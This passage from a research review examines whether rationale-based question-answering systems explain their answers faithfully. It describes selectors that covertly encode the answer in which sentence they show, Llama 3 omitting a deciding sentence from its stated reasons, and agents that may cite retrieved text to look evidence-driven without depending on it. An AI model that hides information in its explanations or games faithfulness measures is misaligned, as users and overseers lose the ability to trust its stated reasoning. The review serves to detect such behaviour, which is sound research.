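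The table overstates the improvement in answers. Its answer-only scores match those listed for an earlier system, Search-R1, while the 7B model trained with the standard algorithm GRPO reached 0.429. CIPO's 0.504 is still a large gain over 0.429, and the additional scoring made each training step only about 5% slower.

The reliance figures need more caution because they are judgements of the agents' written reasoning. A model that has learned to mention the text it retrieved would score well even if it would have given the same answer without that text. In a related analysis, GPT-5.5 classified 70.2% of CIPO's correct answers as driven by evidence, compared with 59.4% for the strongest rival at this size. By that standard, about 30% of CIPO's correct answers still came mainly from memory.

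CIPO trains a model's reasoning, queries and final answer, but not its citations. Its masking signal applies to the reasoning and queries, and only the answer reward applies to the final answer.

### Training the citation and the answer together

*ReFact* (2026) trains a model to cite facts from a long document as it reasons, first on examples with marked evidence and then by reinforcement learning. One reward depends on whether the citations match their sources, and another on whether the question can be answered from the cited content. Training on correct answers alone helped only a little. The effect of the source reward varied by task, and adding the answerability reward gave the best average results for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

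That check brings back part of the select-then-answer design, because the cited text has to be enough to answer the question. But the model still has the whole document when it reasons, so sufficient citations don't show that it needed the cited text. And if the check is only whether a model produces the right answer from the cited text, a checker that had learned to associate shut schools with closed bridges would accept the school sentence.

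## Whether the measures used in these studies test faithfulness

The design of select-then-answer models does not guarantee faithfulness, because the selector's choice of sentence can itself signal the answer to the predictor. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as a hidden code that the two networks can learn together in training. Most of the usual measures fail to detect it.

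### A code in two sentences

Suppose each bridge document has only two sentences. The status sentence reports either that the flood closed the bridge or that the bridge stayed open, and it is correct 90% of the time. The history sentence, "The bridge dates from 1962", is the same in every document. Half the answers are yes, and the selector may keep one sentence.

A faithful selector always keeps the status sentence, and its predictor is right 90% of the time. A second selector keeps the history sentence when the status sentence reports a closure, and the status sentence when it reports an open bridge. Its predictor answers yes whenever it receives the history sentence and no whenever it receives the status sentence, regardless of what the sentence contains. This system is also right 90% of the time, with equally short rationales, but its rationale for every yes is the age of the bridge.

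Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call such rationales Trojan explanations because they carry information in a way that users don't expect. They also describe a "dominant selector", which chooses an answer from one passage, then gives the predictor a different passage that will lead it to the same answer. In their invented film review, which praises a history of Iran but complains that it is too short, the selector could decide from the word "Iran" and give the predictor "disappointed", which looks like a good reason for the answer.

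Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a selector can encode the label by selecting a single feature, if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels. For a yes-or-no question, a selector could encode the answer by which of two sentences it selects. In one of their experiments, a selector kept a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

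### What a good score rules out

High overlap with gold evidence rules out rationales made of irrelevant sentences, so the code above would fail this test half the time. But suppose a headline repeats the status sentence, and annotators mark both. A selector could return the headline when the schools are shut and the status sentence when they are open. No one-sentence selector would overlap more with the gold evidence, yet the answer would depend entirely on whether the schools were open.

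If accuracy holds steady when distractors are added or a correlation reverses, the answers don't depend much on the text or correlation that changed. Steady accuracy was the best evidence that INVRAT had ignored the planted punctuation. However, accuracy measures the selector and predictor together. A selector could ignore the landslide at Ashby, get the answer from the status sentence, and still display the history sentence.

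Masking measures rule out a predictor that gives the same answer whatever text it receives, but the two-sentence code scores well on them. Its predictor assigns yes a probability of 0.90 when given the history sentence and 0.10 when given only the status sentence, which it always maps to no, so comprehensiveness is 0.80. Sufficiency is a perfect 0 because the original prediction already used only the rationale.

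If the answer changes correctly after someone edits the evidence, it can't have come from memory or from the unedited sentences alone. The code passes this test too. When the status sentence changes from closed to open, the selector switches from the history sentence to the status sentence, and the answer switches from yes to no. To test the predictor separately, researchers would have to hold the selection fixed while editing the selected sentence. If they changed "stayed open" to "closed" this way, this predictor would still answer no.

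The remaining measure is simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's answers with the help of its explanations. A good score means the explanations carry information about the model's behaviour. But an observer who notices that "1962" always goes with yes can predict every answer of the coded system. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about usefulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn which answers to distrust and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

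### Looking for the code

Two simple tests can expose the code. One trains a classifier to predict the system's answer from the positions of the selected text alone. The other gives the selected text to an outside predictor that has not trained with the selector. In the two-sentence example, with an ideal outside predictor, the results would be:

| Selector | Accuracy of its own predictor | System's answer predicted from position alone | Accuracy of outside predictor |
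| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always keeps the status sentence | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Uses the code | 90% | 100% | 70% |

The outside predictor does no better than chance on the history sentence and is right 90% of the time on the status sentence, which gives 70% overall.

Jacovi and Goldberg ran the position test on text classifiers. For Lei and colleagues' design, the test predicted the system's decision on 69.1% of film reviews, where chance was 50%, and on 41.4% of news items, where chance was 25%. The test also beat chance on FRESH, which trains its selector first and its predictor afterwards, at 54.2% and 35.4%. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results don't prove that the predictors used the positions. If reviewers tend to put complaints at the end, the positions of the selected text will correlate with the label even when the selector chooses text only for its content.

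Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, ran the outside-predictor test on FEVER and MultiRC, using Paranjape and colleagues' bottleneck design to select individual words. The selector could also drop words from the claim, whereas most question answering systems always pass on the question. Holvoet used this to test for a code by penalising the selector for keeping any of the claim. Without the claim, the predictor lacks the statement it is meant to check, and a model trained on the documents alone reached only 56% test accuracy. With no words from the claim, the penalised systems still scored 80% when they kept a tenth of the words and 78% when they kept a fifth. Their selectors must have passed on something about how the claim compared with the document, but Holvoet could not work out the code. In one example, the system answered correctly from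 a rationale that was almost entirely "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia", repeated several times.

Holvoet measures unfaithfulness as the accuracy of the system's own predictor minus that of an outside predictor on the same rationales. On validation data, the best penalised systems scored 0.82 and the outside predictor 0.49, a gap of 0.33. Ordinary training runs without the penalty also showed a gap, which averaged 0.21 with a tenth of the words and 0.11 with a fifth. Some runs kept only 2% to 4% of the claim and still reached 85% to 86% validation accuracy.

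The evidence for a code is weaker on MultiRC. Systems that kept none of the question or candidate answer scored 60% and 64% on test data. That is not far above the 54.8% they would get by always choosing the more common answer, based on Chen and colleagues' data.

To reduce the gap, Holvoet added a loss that penalises differences between the outputs of the system's predictor and an outside predictor on the same rationale. On FEVER the average gap fell to 0.08 and 0.03, and overlap with gold evidence rose slightly. Some of the drop in the gap is to be expected, since the loss trains the agreement that the gap measures. The loss also does not address the school sentence, because an outside predictor would use it too.

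### When masked text looks unlike the training data

Holvoet's outside predictor was trained on complete inputs, so it may have done badly on fragments because it had never processed any. The same objection applies to every masking measure. If a model changes its answer after a sentence is removed, it may have relied on that sentence, or it may be reacting to an unusual-looking document.

The obvious correction is to train a new predictor on the masked documents, as the evaluation method ROAR does. But Jethani and colleagues point out that this predictor can learn the code as well. In the two-sentence example it would reach 90%, and the code would go undetected. Their alternative, EVAL-X, trains an evaluator on inputs in which each feature has an even chance of being hidden, whatever the content. The evaluator gets used to missing features but can't learn a code, because random masks don't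 contain one. They also built a selector, REAL-X, whose own predictor trains this way. On the handwritten digits, accuracy was:

| Selector | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Learning to Explain*, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, also trained jointly with its predictor | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance, so the single pixel carried almost no information except the code. These results are very clear, but sentence selection would need a different masking rate. If each of 20 sentences has a 50% chance of being kept, exactly one remains in about 1 document in 52,000. The evaluator would train on almost no one-sentence rationales, so it should train instead on random selections of the length that the selector uses.

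EVAL-X has another weakness, which Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, identify with a formal definition. Let z be the displayed text and v its position. The rationale encodes the answer Y if

P(Y | text at v is z, selector chose v) ≠ P(Y | text at v is z)

The history sentence meets this definition. The answer is yes in 50% of the documents that contain it, but in 90% of those where the selector displays it. Puli and colleagues prove that a rationale with the best possible EVAL-X score contains no code. But a limit on length can put that score out of reach, and then a code may score better than an honest but uninformative rationale. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, therefore subtracts a penalty:

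STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about Y in the selector's choice, given the displayed text)

Here EVAL-X is the average log probability of the correct answer. In the two-sentence example, with α = 20 as in their experiments, the scores in bits are:

| Selector | EVAL-X | Information in the choice | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always keeps the status sentence | −0.47 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Uses the code | −0.73 | 0.27 | −6.04 |
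| Always keeps the history sentence | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

EVAL-X ranks the code above the selector that always shows the history sentence, and STRIPE-X reverses that order. A STRIPE-X score below the negative entropy of the answer (−1 bit here) indicates a code.

Even REAL-X can encode by this measure. Puli and colleagues gave it images made of four patches, in which a colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. REAL-X could select one patch. It always selected the picture that set the label and never the colour, so its choice revealed the colour. Training the predictor separately did not prevent this.

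They found the same fault in explanations from the language model Llama 3. The first sentence of each review gave one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film, and the second either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. The prompt told the model to list every word its selection depended on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Multi-hop questions have a similar structure, because one fact determines which other fact matters. However, STRIPE-X depends on estimated probabilities, and the researchers chose α = 20 because it separated known coded rationales from uncoded ones.

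*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) makes another correction, replacing the unselected parts with random draws from other examples instead of blanking them. In the bridge documents, the predictor would then always receive a status sentence and a history sentence, and the code would stop working because the predictor could not tell which one the selector had kept. On synthetic data where one variable determined which others mattered, *Hide&Seek* identified that variable 100% of the time and INVASE about 51%. *Hide&Seek* did less well on credit-card records with highly correlated features, where 28% to 39% of its selections were wrong on the tests with such a variable.

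Ellinson and colleagues did not run tests on text, where replacement is harder. A sentence from another article often looks out of place, so a predictor could learn to recognise the replacements and infer which sentences the selector chose. Replacement can also give different results from masking, as Allchin found with conflicting facts. None of the experiments with EVAL-X, STRIPE-X or random replacement involved question answering.

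### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that classifying explanation methods as either faithful or unfaithful is unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and must misdescribe the model on some inputs, which means a thorough enough search will find a counterexample to any method. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input.

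The two-sentence code shows why the second option is useful. The code's choice of sentence carries 0.27 bits of extra information on average, but 0.53 bits when it displays the history sentence and none when it displays the status sentence. A user could trust its rationales for no and ignore those for yes, but could not tell this from the average. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open how to measure the degree of faithfulness and how much would be enough. STRIPE-X and Holvoet's gap are partial answers, since both measure codes but neither covers every way a rationale can mislead.

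They also want researchers to evaluate faithfulness without relying on gold evidence, users' performance or human judgements of quality. People can't judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because if they understood the reasoning they wouldn't need the explanation. Gold evidence shows what a model should have used, but a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to show what the model did use. They consider plausible but unfaithful explanations especially dangerous in settings such as courts, where a judge might rely on a model's stated reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

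By this standard, most of the evidence for the training methods concerns plausibility.

### Scoring only the correct answers

Researchers often test faithfulness only on questions that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that this can change the result. They gave language models arithmetic problems whose later steps use earlier results, then changed one intermediate value. A model passed if it gave the correct answer to the changed problem. Let A be 1 if the model passes and C be 1 if its original answer was correct. The pass rate among correct answers then exceeds the overall pass rate by

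gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

For GLM-5.3, 507 of 1,000 problems passed (50.7%), as did 299 of the 515 that it had originally answered correctly (58.1%). Harder problems tend to lower both accuracy and the pass rate, so excluding wrong answers also excludes many of the failures. The number of steps that could be edited accounted for 43% of the gap, and the rest is unexplained.

| Model | Originally correct | Passed, all problems | Passed, correct answers only |
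| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% |

The two least accurate models gain the most. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks first on all problems and third on correct answers only, but the top three are then within a point of each other, well within the noise. Pan and Pan construct a case with a much larger reversal, but it requires models that often use shortcuts, and they detected no shortcuts in their main runs.

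The formula is an algebraic identity, so it also holds for sentence selection if A records whether the answer changes when the displayed sentence disappears. The size of the gap need not carry over from arithmetic. Comparisons before and after training are especially exposed, because training changes which questions the model gets right. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

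| | Correct answers | Correct answers that depend on the rationale | Wrong answers that depend on the rationale | Share among correct answers | Share among all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 600 | 480 | 120 | 80% | 60% |
| After training | 800 | 560 | 60 | 70% | 62% |

A study that scored only correct answers would report that dependence on the rationale fell by ten points, although it rose slightly overall. Xu and colleagues' bypass rate and Allchin's scores on QASPER both leave out questions that the model initially got wrong. Researchers can usually include these questions, because masking can change a wrong answer as well as a right one. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every answer whenever the test allows it.

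### Predicting a model's next answer

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured simulatability on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. They made 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage. An observer received a model's answer to the first question and had to predict its answer to the second, with or without an explanation of the first answer. The observer was another language model, GPT-5-mini. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

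| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top-ranked evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Whole sentences helped much more than single words, which is encouraging for sentence selection. But these sentences came from a method that perturbs the passage to find what influenced an existing answer, not from a system that selects sentences first and then answers from them.

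The result for reasoning shows why simulatability is a poor test of faithfulness. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but also those of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and questions that would help with any model. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions the Office of Eastern Medicine, the subject of the second question. The observer could predict the model's reply from that fact without learning how the model works. Swapping the influential sentences between models in the same way would show how much of their benefit is model-specific.

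### Testing a training method before and after

To find out whether a training method makes rationales more faithful, researchers would have to hold everything else fixed. Comparisons between papers can't do this, because the models, selection lengths and datasets all differ. A suitable experiment would start from one trained system and make two copies. One copy would continue with ordinary training and the other with the new method, for the same number of steps and with the same number of selected sentences. The researchers would repeat this over several random seeds and run three tests on every question, before and after the extra training:

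1. **Masking.** Remove the displayed sentences, then remove an equal number of others. Score the change with an evaluator trained on random selections of the same length, and repeat the test with replacement sentences in place of blanks.
2. **Altered evidence.** Edit the closure sentence before selection, when the answer should change, and the school sentence, when it should not. Then fix the selection and edit the displayed sentence, to check that the predictor uses its content.
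3. **Leakage.** Give the displayed sentences to an outside predictor trained on random selections, and compare its accuracy with that of the system's own predictor.

No published study appears to have run all three on one training method. Together they could distinguish improvements that look the same when measured by overlap with gold evidence. If edits to the school sentence stop changing the answer but the leakage gap stays the same, the method has improved the evidence behind the answers without making the display more faithful. If the gap closes but edits to the school sentence still change the answer, the display is more faithful, but the model still relies on the wrong evidence.
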